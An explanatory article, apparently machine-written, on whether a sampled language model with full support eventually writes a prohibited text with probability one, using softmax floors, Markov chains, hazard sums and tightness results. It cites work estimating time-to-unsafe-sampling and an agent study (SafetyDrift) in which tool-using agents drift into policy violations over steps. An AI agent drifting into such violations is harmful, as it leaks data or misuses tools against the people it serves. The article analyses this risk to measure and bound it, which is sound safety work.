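# Whether a sampled language model eventually produces a prohibited output with probability one

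## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. Developers train the models to make some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon or a private person's home address, very improbable, but training seldom makes them impossible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note that the probability of a harmful answer can be extremely small but is "rarely exactly zero".

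The argument is that if a prohibited output has some chance of appearing at every moment, a model that runs for long enough must eventually produce it. This resembles the infinite monkey theorem, which states that a monkey striking typewriter keys at random forever will type any given text with probability one. Unlike the monkey's keystrokes, however, each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. Whether the conclusion holds for a language model depends on exactly how the model generates text, and on what "long enough" and "must" mean.

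### How a language model writes

The unit of writing is the token, which is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) recounts that in 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov counted how often one token followed another in a long text, which gave him a probability for the next token based only on the one before it. Today's models base this probability on far more tokens, but still a finite number. The context window is the maximum number of recent tokens on which the next-token probabilities depend.

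Nazeri and colleagues describe the writing process as a loop. The model reads the context and computes a probability for every token in its finite vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context. If the context window is full, the oldest token drops out. The loop repeats until the program draws the end-of-sequence token, which closes the response, or the response reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a probability of 0.001.

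The probabilities themselves come from scores. For each token the network computes a number, positive or negative, which engineers call a logit. The softmax formula turns the scores z₁, z₂, …, zₙ of the n tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose the context is "For breakfast she drank" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

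| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| coffee | 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.268 |
| petrol | −6 | 0.000000002 | 0.00004 | 0.005 |

The probability of "petrol" drops from about one in 200 to one in 500 million as the temperature falls, but it does not reach zero at any of these settings. The formula always gives a positive probability when the scores are finite, because the exponential of a finite number is positive and the denominator is a finite sum of such exponentials. The probability would be zero only if the token's score were minus infinity or if a step after the softmax removed the token. Some samplers include such a step.

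The same formula gives a floor on a token's probability. If a token's score is g below the highest score, every term in the denominator is at most exp(g/T) times the token's own term, so the token's probability is at least exp(−g/T)/n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a gap of 30 and a temperature of 1, the floor is about 10⁻¹⁸. This is tiny but fixed, and it holds as long as the gap stays at 30 or below.

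### Markov chains, hitting times and hazards

Mathematicians use Markov chains to study how such a loop behaves in the long run. A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, borrows R. A. Howard's picture of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the odds of landing on each pad next depend only on the pad the frog is sitting on.

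A language model with a context window fits the definition if the state is the text in the window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) work this out in full in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Their smallest example has a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. A commercial model has vastly more, but still a finite number. They also trained a small model and measured how temperature affects its long-run behaviour. At a temperature of 2, the model took about 30 steps to settle into long-run frequencies that did not depend on the starting text. At a temperature of 1 it took about 300 steps, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. A setting that leaves every token possible can therefore still greatly change the waiting time.

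An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves once it enters. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunkard on a street with five corners, numbered 0 to 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he walks left or right with equal probability. Corner 0 is his home and corner 4 is a bar. He stays at whichever he reaches, so both are absorbing.

The hitting time of a set of states is the number of steps until the chain first enters the set. LibreTexts' *Transience and Recurrence for Discrete Time Chains* defines it as infinite if the chain never does. If the drunkard starts at corner 2, his hitting time for "home or bar" is four steps on average. He can reach the bar from there, but his hitting time for the bar alone is infinite half the time, because he ends up at home instead.

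The hazard at a given step is the probability that the chain enters the set at that step, given that it has not entered it before. For a drunkard starting at corner 2, the hazard of ending his walk is 0 at the first step, since both neighbouring corners are street corners, and 1/2 at the second. If he is still walking after the second step, he is back at corner 2, so the hazard continues to alternate between 0 and 1/2.

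The probability of having avoided the set for t steps is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ), where hᵢ is the hazard at step i. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on machine-learning agents that can get stuck in states they cannot undo, uses this product and notes that it approaches zero as t grows if the hazard never falls below some fixed positive number. With a constant hazard of 1%, the chance of having avoided the set is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

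For a language model, the set of interest is the prohibited set, which contains the outputs that someone has designated as undesired. It could be every text that contains a particular password. Nazeri and colleagues simplify the analysis by adding the condition that a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever tokens follow. The model may go on to write something innocent, but the question here is whether a prohibited output ever appears, so one can treat the process as absorbed the first time one does.

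### Possible, almost sure and logically necessary

The argument concludes that the model eventually produces a prohibited output "with probability one". This is easy to confuse with two other claims, that the model can produce such an output and that it would be a contradiction for it never to do so. A fair coin can land heads on a single toss, but the probability is only one half. If the coin is tossed forever, it lands heads at least once with probability one, yet an endless run of tails is not a contradiction.

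A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024, and a hundred times in a row with probability about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the tossing never ends, the probability of heads every time is smaller than any positive number, so it is zero. All heads is still possible. Every particular endless sequence has probability zero, and one of them has to occur. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes the apparent paradox that the total probability must be one, but adding up zeros gives zero. Probabilities can be added this way only over outcomes that can be put in a list (a first, a second, a third and so on), and there are too many endless sequences for any list.

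In mathematics, an event happens almost surely if its probability is one. If a fair coin is tossed forever, at least one tail almost surely comes up. This is not logically necessary, because an endless sequence of heads is possible, although its probability is zero. In a million tosses, a tail is extremely likely but not almost sure, because the probability of all heads is still positive.

When the argument succeeds, it shows that endless runs without a prohibited output have a combined probability of zero. It does not show that such a run is inconceivable, or when the first prohibited output will occur. The hitting time is almost surely finite, but it may be ten steps or 10⁸⁰.

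### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument reads as follows.

1. Full support: in every context, every token has a probability above zero.
2. So, from every context, a prohibited text has a positive probability of coming next.
3. That probability has a uniform lower bound: one positive number that it never falls below, whatever the context and however long the run.
4. The process never stops.
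5. The prohibited set contains at least one text that the model can write.

Conclusion: the hitting time of the prohibited set is finite almost surely.

If premise 5 holds, there is a prohibited text the model can produce, and premise 2 follows from full support by multiplying the probabilities of that text's tokens. For example, if the text has 20 tokens and each has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 given the tokens before it, the whole text has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸⁰. Premise 5 is usually trivially true, but it fails if every prohibited text uses symbols outside the model's vocabulary or is longer than the longest response the system allows.

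Premise 3 is stronger than premise 2. If the probability is only known to be positive in every context, it can keep falling during a run, possibly so quickly that the model has a nonzero chance of never producing the prohibited text. A finite context window prevents this because it allows only finitely many contexts, so the probability can't fall below the smallest of their positive values.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion, because together they make the product of survival probabilities go to zero. Full support is the usual reason for believing premise 3, but not the only possible one. A sampler that removes half the vocabulary at each step may still leave a route to some prohibited text from every context, and then the conclusion holds without premise 1.

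Full support is also in tension with premise 4. Under full support, the end-of-sequence token, like any other token, has a positive probability in every context, and reasoning of the same form suggests that the response will end. Researchers who compute probabilities for complete responses often assume this. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, assumes in one of its proofs that generation ends with probability one, and notes that a maximum length guarantees it. Premise 4 is therefore false for an ordinary chatbot answer, and the argument needs some other process that keeps going.

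### What "eventually" may refer to

"Eventually" could mean after enough tokens in a single endless response, with the end-of-sequence token disabled or ignored. The mathematics fits this case most directly, but this case least resembles the systems people use.

Over the life of a deployment, "eventually" means after some number of responses, since each response ends but users keep asking questions. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calls the hitting time in this setting "time-to-unsafe-sampling", the number of responses to a given prompt until the first unsafe one. Its example is a request for a joke to make one's grandfather laugh, which may yield many harmless jokes and then one that demeans a minority. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average wait is 1/p responses.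 That is a million responses for p = 10⁻⁶, a value the paper mentions as plausible for a well-trained model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) refers to models with hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million people each sent one prompt with a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe answer, about 100 of them would get one, all in a single day if they sent their prompts on the same day. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not, for example when an attacker revises the prompt after each failure. The risk can also fall, for example when a developer retrains the model, and a deployment that keeps getting safer may violate premise 3.

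For a long-running agent, a model that acts through tools such as e-mail and file access, "eventually" is measured in steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) published almost the full argument for this case in *SafetyDrift*. They recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, sorted each step into one of five risk levels, with "violated" as an absorbing state, and estimated the probabilities of moving between levels. In the resulting Markov chain, the agent reaches a violation with probability one from every level. They conclude that the practical question is when a violation will occur, rather than whether it will.

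In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, a violation is eventually certain because the estimated chances of moving to a higher risk level are positive and are held constant over unlimited time. They attribute the certainty to the model's rule that an agent's exposure to sensitive data and its use of powerful tools can rise but never fall, but that rule alone is not enough, since an agent that reads only public files forever also satisfies it. The certainty is somewhat suspect, because the recorded runs lasted 2 to 25 steps and so cannot show that premise 3 holds over thousands. The risk also differs greatly between tasks. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% from any level.

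The choice of horizon can also reverse the answer for the same system. *REVERSAL-BENCH* observes that resetting an agent after a fixed number of steps keeps its risk within that window below one. With a hazard of at most 1% per step and a reset after 50 steps, the risk per window is at most about 39%. But if the operator starts new windows forever, and each carries at least some fixed positive risk, eventual failure again has probability one.

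For any choice of horizon, a process produces a prohibited output with probability one if it satisfies all five premises, but may never produce one if any premise fails.

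## Why a finite context window makes the outcome certain

A model with full support and a finite context window satisfies premise 3, the uniform lower bound. If such a model never stops, it almost surely writes a prohibited text, and the proof takes only a few lines once the model is expressed as a Markov chain.

### From language model to Markov chain

Zekri and colleagues describe the chain with two numbers, the vocabulary size T and the context window K. (T stood for the temperature in the previous section. Here the temperature is τ, as in their paper.)

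A single token carries too little information to serve as a state. In an example from Zekri and colleagues, a model continues the text "I am the" with the word "danger". The probability of "danger" depends on all three words, and someone who knew only that the last word was "the" could not work it out. The states are therefore whole texts, namely all sequences of between one and K tokens. There are T sequences of length one, T² of length two and so on, so the number of states is

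T + T² + … + Tᴷ = T(Tᴷ − 1)/(T − 1)

For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, T is 50,257 and K is 2,048, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states.

Each step adds one token and, if the text already has K tokens, removes the oldest. In the previous section's example, with a window of three and the two tokens written as 0 and 1, the text "01" can become "010" or "011". "011" already fills the window, so it loses its leading 0 and becomes "110" or "111". It cannot become "000" in one step, because its last two tokens, both 1, stay in the window.

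Each state therefore has exactly T possible successors, each with the probability the model assigns to the added token. The transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. In the binary example it has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which only 28 are above zero. The matrix for GPT-3 is far too large to store, but Zekri and colleagues point out that running the model once on a text gives that text's row.

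### Why every text stays within reach

A run's text grows until it fills the K-token window and never shrinks, so texts shorter than K tokens occur only at the beginning. These shorter texts are transient states, meaning that the chain eventually leaves them for good.

The model can get from any of the Tᴷ full windows to any other by writing the target's tokens in order, which takes K steps and pushes out all the old tokens. For example, it can get from "000" to "101" by the route 000 → 001 → 010 → 101. Under full support, every step on such a route has a positive probability. A recurrent class is a set of states in which the chain can get from any state to any other but can never leave the set. Zekri and colleagues prove that the full windows form the only recurrent class.

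A finite chain almost surely visits every state of its recurrent class infinitely often. If a prohibited text fits in the window, at least one full window contains it, so the model almost surely writes it infinitely often.

The chain also has a unique stationary distribution, which gives each state a long-run probability that does not depend on the prompt. After enough steps, the probability that the window holds a particular text is close to that text's long-run probability. This is zero for texts too short to fill the window and positive for every text that fills it.

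Since every full window keeps a positive probability, the model almost surely leaves any loop it enters, although this may take a very long time. Zekri and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the loop "deterministic" when they suggest that a model that reaches the stationary distribution should fall into repetition, a fault that users do observe.

They also give a bound on how fast the chain settles. For n of at least K, the probability of being in a given state after n steps differs from its long-run value by at most

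(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly K steps.

This bound is almost useless for a large model. Starting from one full window, the probabilities of the Tᴷ windows possible K steps later add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/Tᴷ. For GPT-3, 1/Tᴷ is about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, so the bound stays above 1% for more than 10⁹⁶³¹ steps. The model may settle much sooner than the bound guarantees.

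### A model with fourteen states

The small model that Zekri and colleagues trained has the 14 states of the binary example. It is a GPT-like model with 12,688 parameters, according to their slides for a talk. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits, in which each digit was 0 if the sum of the previous three was even and 1 if it was odd. They then prompted the model with each of the 14 possible texts and recorded the next-digit probabilities. The resulting matrix had the predicted division into transient and recurrent states. In the stationary distribution, the windows that had occurred in the training sequence had almost equal probabilities, which were much higher than those of the other windows.

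The training rule helps to explain why the chain settled so much more slowly at low temperatures. A text that follows the rule strictly can never leave the loop in which it starts, and there are four loops:

- 000 repeats forever.
- 111 repeats forever.
- 010 and 101 alternate.
- 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another in that order.

The model moves from one loop to another only when it breaks the rule by drawing the less likely digit. If the two digits' scores differ by 3, softmax gives the less likely digit a probability of about 18% at a temperature of 2, 5% at 1, and 3 in 10 million at 0.2. The gap of 3 is only an illustration, but it fits the settling times that Zekri and colleagues measured at those temperatures.

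If "111" were the prohibited text, the model would eventually write it with probability one at all three temperatures. But at temperature 0.2 and with a gap of 3, a model that started from "000" would write more than three million zeros on average before its first 1.

A higher temperature always raises the probability of the least likely token, and so strengthens any guarantee based on that probability. But it makes a prohibited text less likely after a given prompt if that text is already the model's most likely continuation.

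### The proof

The recurrent-class argument applies only to prohibited texts that fit in the context window, and it does not bound the waiting time. An elementary argument covers texts of any length and also bounds the waiting time. Let the prohibited text be a string of m tokens.

1. **The smallest token probability.** Under full support and with finitely many contexts, the model's next-token probabilities have a smallest value above zero. Call it η.

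2. **One block of m steps.** Whatever the context, the probability that the next m tokens are exactly the prohibited string is a product of m next-token probabilities. Each is at least η, so the product is at least ηᵐ. Call this number δ.

3. **Many blocks.** Divide the run into consecutive blocks of m tokens. Whatever the model wrote in the earlier blocks, the next block fails to be the prohibited string with probability at most 1 − δ. After n steps the model has completed ⌊n/m⌋ blocks, so

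   P(the string has not appeared after n steps) ≤ (1 − δ)^⌊n/m⌋

4. **An endless run.** Since 1 − δ is less than one, the right-hand side tends to zero as n grows. A run that never contains the string does not contain it in the first n steps either, so the probability of never writing it is at most (1 − δ)^⌊n/m⌋ for every n. The only probability that small is zero.

5. **The expected wait.** If each block succeeds with probability at least δ, the expected number of blocks until the first success is at most 1/δ. The expected wait is therefore at most m/δ steps.

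Step 3 requires only a positive lower bound on the chance of success that holds whatever came before. The blocks therefore do not have to be independent, and in a language model they are not, since what the model writes in one block changes the probabilities in the next.

The finite window matters only in step 1. Without it, there are infinitely many contexts, and the probabilities may have no positive lower bound. Du and colleagues give an example in which the probability of stopping is always positive but shrinks too fast to guarantee that the text ends.

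### How small the guaranteed probability is

The proof shows that η exists without giving its value. Zekri and colleagues derive an explicit floor while proving a different result, about how much training data a model needs. They show that no token's probability can be below

1 / (T · exp(2B/τ))

where B measures the total size of the weights in the network's last layer, which turns an internal vector into one score per token. For Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, they estimate B as roughly T√r, where r is the length of the internal vector. With T = 128,000 and r = 4,096, B is about 8.2 million. At a temperature of 1, the floor is about 10 to the power of minus 7.1 million.

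The true minimum probability should be much higher, because B adds up the weights of all 128,000 tokens, while the gap between two scores depends only on those two tokens' weights. Under the same assumptions about the network, every score lies between −64 and 64, so no token's score can be more than 128 below the highest. The floor formula from the previous section then gives exp(−128)/128,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶¹.

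For a prohibited string of 20 tokens, even this better floor makes δ only about 10⁻¹²¹⁴, so the expected wait is at most about 2 × 10¹²¹⁵ tokens. This is a worst-case bound rather than a forecast, because it assumes that each of the 20 tokens is as improbable as any token could be in any context. In a context that makes the string likely, the model may write it almost at once.

### Long strings, user messages and stopping

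The prohibited string may be longer than the context window. In step 2 each token's probability depends only on the K tokens before it, so it is at least η even after the beginning of the string has dropped out of the window. A model with a window of 2,000 tokens will almost surely write any given text of 5,000 tokens eventually, although the whole text never fits in the window. Because the window alone is then not enough to determine whether the string has appeared, defining a hitting time requires adding to each state a record of how much of the string the model has just written, but the number of states is still finite.

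The bound also holds if users add text, because step 2 applies to every possible context, whoever wrote it. Users can raise the probability of the prohibited string, for instance by asking for it, but no message can lower it below δ. The model must write at least m tokens in a row between messages, and n then counts only the tokens in complete blocks of m.

This assumes that the string is prohibited in every context, as a password would be. The sentence "Yes, you can take both together" is harmless in answer to a question about library books but may be dangerous in answer to one about two medicines. A model that writes on its own almost surely produces the dangerous question followed by the dangerous answer, because the two together are a longer string. In a conversation, the question has to come from a user, and the proof does not guarantee that anyone will ask it.

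The proof applies to any string, harmful or not, so the model will also almost surely write any given refusal, any given recipe, and a correct proof of every theorem. If several strings are prohibited, the wait for the first one to appear is no longer than the wait for any particular one.

In the chain that Zekri and colleagues define, every state has T successors, so generation never ends. If the vocabulary contains a stopping token, the chain treats it like any other token and continues after it. *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) instead includes a chatbot's two stopping rules, the end-of-sequence token and the maximum length, and shows that the probabilities of all the texts at which generation can end add up to one. Under these rules, a single response can contain only finitely many blocks, so the bound in step 3 never reaches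 zero.

### A chain with two letters

A small example shows how the exact wait compares with the bound. Suppose that a model writes only the letters a and b and has a window of one token, with these probabilities:

| Last letter | Probability that the next letter is a | Probability that the next letter is b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The prohibited string is "bb", which is longer than the window. To find its hitting time, treat the process as absorbed once "bb" appears. Before that, there are two states, "the last letter is a" and "the last letter is b". Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between these two states only, with the state a first:

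| Q | to a | to b |
|---|---|---|
| from a | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| from b | 0.8 | 0 |

The entry from b to b is zero because a second b completes the prohibited string and leads to absorption. The second row therefore sums to only 0.8.

The entries of Q², Q³ and so on give the probabilities of being in each state after two steps, three steps and so on without having been absorbed. Adding up these probabilities over all steps, including the starting point, gives the expected number of visits to each state before absorption. The sum is

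I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the matrix version of the formula 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Textbooks call (I − Q)⁻¹ the fundamental matrix.

Here I − Q has the rows (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.8, 1). Its determinant is 0.01 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.002. To invert a two-by-two matrix, one swaps the diagonal entries, changes the signs of the other two and divides everything by the determinant. The result is:

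| (I − Q)⁻¹ | visits to a | visits to b | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting from a | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| starting from b | 400 | 5 | 405 |

Each visit takes one step, so the expected wait equals the total number of visits, which is 505 steps if the last letter was a and 405 if it was b.

One can check the second figure without matrices. In the long run, switches from a to b are as frequent as switches from b to a, so one letter in 81 is a b (80/81 × 0.01 = 1/81 × 0.8). After a b, the next letter is another b one time in five, so one letter in 405 completes a "bb". Each "bb" ends in b, so the average wait from b to the next "bb" is 405 letters.

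Calculating δ more carefully tightens the general bound. Step 2 uses the smallest token probability, 0.01, for both letters of "bb", which gives δ = 0.01² = 0.0001 and an expected wait of at most 2/0.0001 = 20,000 steps. But the second b always follows a b, so its probability is 0.2. The smallest probability of writing "bb" in the next two steps is therefore 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, starting from the state a, and the bound falls to 2/0.002 = 1,000 steps.

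This is still about twice the exact figure, mainly because the proof counts only strings that fill a block exactly. It ignores a "bb" whose first letter ends one block and whose second letter begins the next. The probability of having avoided "bb" shows the same gap:

| Letters written after an a | Exact probability of no "bb" so far | Bound with δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 37% |
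| 5,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Nobody can invert the matrix for a chain with 10⁹⁶²⁸ states, so the wait before a real model produces a prohibited output has to be estimated, by sampling or some other method.

### The infinite monkey theorem

The classical version of this result is the infinite monkey theorem, whose typing monkeys Émile Borel introduced in 1913. The theorem assumes that keystrokes are independent and all keys are equally likely, so on a keyboard with T keys, the probability of typing a given string of m characters in the next m keystrokes is 1/Tᵐ. The proof is the block argument with δ = 1/Tᵐ. The argument also works for a language model with a finite context window. Each token's probability depends on the preceding text, but this dependence cannot push the probability of the string below a fixed positive number.

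Borel illustrated how improbable violations of the laws of statistical mechanics are by comparing them to a million typing monkeys reproducing the contents of the world's great libraries. The monkeys would almost certainly fail in any realistic amount of time, even though they would succeed almost surely if given unlimited time.

Stephen Woodcock and Jay Falletta's *A Numerical Evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024) considers 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one of 30 keys every second until the end of the universe, assumed to be about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. Together they would press about 6 × 10¹¹² keys. There are about 2 × 10¹¹² possible texts of 76 characters, roughly a line of print, so the chimpanzees would probably type any given one. But for a given text of 100 characters, the probability is at most the number of keystrokes divided by 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. Woodcock and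 Falletta conclude that the infinite theorem is misleading about a finite universe.

The comparison with monkeys can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a language model's probability of writing a given sentence can change enormously with the prompt. Suppose a prohibited text has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 given the ones before it. The whole text then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and a service that gives a million responses a day would take about 10⁵⁴ days to produce it. If another prompt raises each token's probability to 0.5, the text has a probability of about one in a million, and the service would produce it about once a day.

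## Whether a positive probability at every step is enough

In the previous section, a finite context window kept the probability of the prohibited text above a fixed positive lower bound. Without such a bound, the probability can shrink so fast that the model may never write the text, even in an endless run. An exact criterion determines how fast the probability must shrink for this to happen.

### Adding up the hazards

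Let hₜ again be the hazard at step t. A run that never enters the prohibited set has to survive every step, so

P(never) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If any hazard equals one, this product is zero. If all the hazards are below one, the product is zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is infinite.

1. **If the sum is infinite, the product is zero.** For every number x, 1 − x is at most exp(−x). The product of the first t factors is therefore at most exp(−(h₁ + … + hₜ)), which tends to zero as the sum grows without limit.

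2. **If the sum is finite, the product is positive.** From some step N onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. A run that has survived up to step N then enters the set later with probability less than 1/2, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of surviving up to step N is positive, since it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The probability of never entering the set is more than half of that positive number.

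Premise 3, the uniform lower bound, is therefore stronger than the argument needs. A constant floor makes the sum infinite, but so does a hazard that falls towards zero slowly enough. Premise 2, that the probability is positive at every step, is too weak.

### Three examples

Suppose the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1)², so that it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability of surviving step t is 1 − 1/(t + 1)², which equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². The first three factors of the product are

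(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4)

Suppose a process that has not yet entered the prohibited set enters it at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)². The probability that it stays out through step t is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). This approaches 1/2 as t grows, so half of all runs never enter the set, even though the chance of entering is positive at every step. The per-step probabilities add up to only about 0.645.

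With a hazard of 1/(t + 1) at step t (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), the probability of surviving t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). This tends to zero, so the process almost surely enters the set. The expected wait is the sum of the probabilities that the wait exceeds 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. This sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Yet half of all runs enter the set at the first step. The expected wait is infinite because a few runs are extremely long. About one in a million lasts more than a million steps, and about one in a billion lasts more than a billion.

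With a constant hazard h, the process also enters the set with probability one, but the expected wait is only 1/h steps, which is 100 for h = 0.01.

| Steps | Survival with hazard 1/(t + 1)² | Survival with hazard 1/(t + 1) | Survival with constant hazard 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.00005% | 0.0001% | about 10⁻⁴³⁶³ % |

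The constant hazard looks the safest of the three after ten steps but is the most dangerous after a thousand. No finite record of a process can show whether its hazards have an infinite sum, because that depends only on later steps. Any claim that a prohibited output is certain must therefore rest on knowledge of how the process works.

### Why the criterion needs hazards

The criterion is closely related to the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory about infinite sequences of events. By the first, if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, almost surely only finitely many of them happen. By the second, if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, almost surely infinitely many happen. Du and colleagues derive the criterion from these lemmas by constructing independent events whose probabilities are the hazards.

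Without independence, the probabilities of a prohibited response at each step can sum to infinity without making one certain to appear. Suppose an operator tosses a coin once, before the service starts. On tails, the operator installs a filter that blocks every prohibited response. On heads, there is no filter, and each response independently has a 1% chance of being prohibited. Before the toss, each response has a 0.5% chance of being prohibited, so the sum over infinitely many responses is infinite. But the probability that a prohibited response ever appears is only one half, because the filter blocks them all if the coin lands tails.

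The first hazard is 0.5%, but each harmless response makes it more likely that the coin landed tails, so the hazard falls. After 500 harmless responses it is about 0.0065%. The sum of all the hazards is finite, so a prohibited output isn't certain. Someone who adds up the average risk per response, without accounting for the earlier harmless responses, may wrongly conclude that it is.

### Texts that may never end

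Du and colleagues developed this mathematics to study the end-of-sequence token rather than prohibited outputs. They wanted to know when a language model is tight, meaning that it almost surely finishes its text. In a model that is not tight, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, the probabilities for each next token still add up to one. However, the total probability of all finite texts is less than one, and the missing probability belongs to texts that never end.

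The theorem applies the criterion above to stopping. A model is tight if and only if the hazard of the end-of-sequence token equals one at some step or the hazards have an infinite sum. Calculating the hazard at a given step requires averaging the stopping probability over every text of that length, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. There are far too many texts for this, so Du and colleagues mostly use a simpler test. A model is tight if the probability of stopping at each step t is at least f(t), whatever the text so far, and the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … is infinite.

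A model can be tight without a positive stopping probability at every step. For example, a model that stops with probability 0.1 at each even step and never at odd steps is tight, because its stopping probabilities sum to infinity.

A positive probability at every step is not enough either. The paper's example is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. The vocabulary consists of the letter a and the end-of-sequence token. The hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every step. The score of the letter a equals this number, and the score of the end-of-sequence token is always 0. When the hidden state is s, softmax gives a stopping probability of 1/(exp(s) + 1), which falls from 50% to 27%, 12%, 4.7%, 1.8% and so on.

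These probabilities never reach zero, but they add up to only about 0.96. The network stops with probability 0.702, and otherwise writes the letter a forever. If it has not stopped at any of its first five opportunities, the chance that it ever will is about 1%.

In another example from the paper, a small change to the network makes the hidden state grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. The stopping probability becomes exactly 1/(t + 1), as in the example with the infinite expected wait. The network is therefore tight, meaning that it almost surely stops, but the average length of its texts is infinite.

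The two networks differ in how fast the gap between the two scores grows. A gap of g makes the less likely token about exp(g) times less probable. If the gap grows like log t, the token's probability falls like 1/t and its sum over all steps is infinite, but if the gap grows like 2 log t, the probability falls like 1/t² and the sum is finite. Du and colleagues generalize this by showing that a recurrent network is tight if the length of its hidden state vector, multiplied by a constant that depends on the output weights, eventually stays at or below log t.

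### Why a transformer's probabilities have a floor

Most current language models are transformers, which process a whole text through a fixed number of layers. Du and colleagues prove that every such model is tight, even if its context can grow without limit. Their proof uses compact sets, which for vectors are sets that are bounded and include their own boundary. A continuous function maps a compact set to another compact set, and a continuous function whose values are numbers reaches a smallest value on any compact set.

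1. **The input vectors lie in a compact set.** The model turns each token into a vector by adding a word vector, from a finite list, to a position vector whose entries lie between −1 and 1.

2. **Attention keeps the vectors bounded.** In the attention step, the model replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors in the text, with weights that add up to one. An average cannot be longer than the longest vector that goes into it. This is true whether the text has ten tokens or ten billion, so the bound does not depend on the length of the text.

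3. **The other operations keep them bounded too.** They are continuous functions that act on one vector at a time, so they map a compact set to a compact set.

4. **The number of layers is fixed.** After the last layer, all the vectors still lie in one compact set, the same for texts of every length.

5. **The stopping probability has a minimum.** Softmax makes the stopping probability a continuous function of the final vector, and this function is positive everywhere. On a compact set it reaches a smallest value, which must also be positive.

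The stopping probability therefore never falls below some positive number ε, and since the sum of ε over infinitely many steps is infinite, the model is tight. The argument does not work for recurrent networks in general because they apply their update once per token, so the number of operations grows with the length of the text, and the hidden state may grow too.

Du and colleagues state this result only for the end-of-sequence token, but we can infer from their proof that every token has such a floor. Steps 1 to 4 do not involve any particular output token, and step 5 works for any token because softmax gives each one a positive probability that depends continuously on the same final vector. Each token therefore has a positive minimum probability, and since the vocabulary is finite, the smallest of these minima is also positive. If an operator disables the end-of-sequence token to keep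 the model writing, the probabilities of the other tokens only go up.

With this floor, the block proof from the previous section doesn't require a finite context window. So a transformer that has unlimited context and never stops generating will almost surely produce any given string of tokens.

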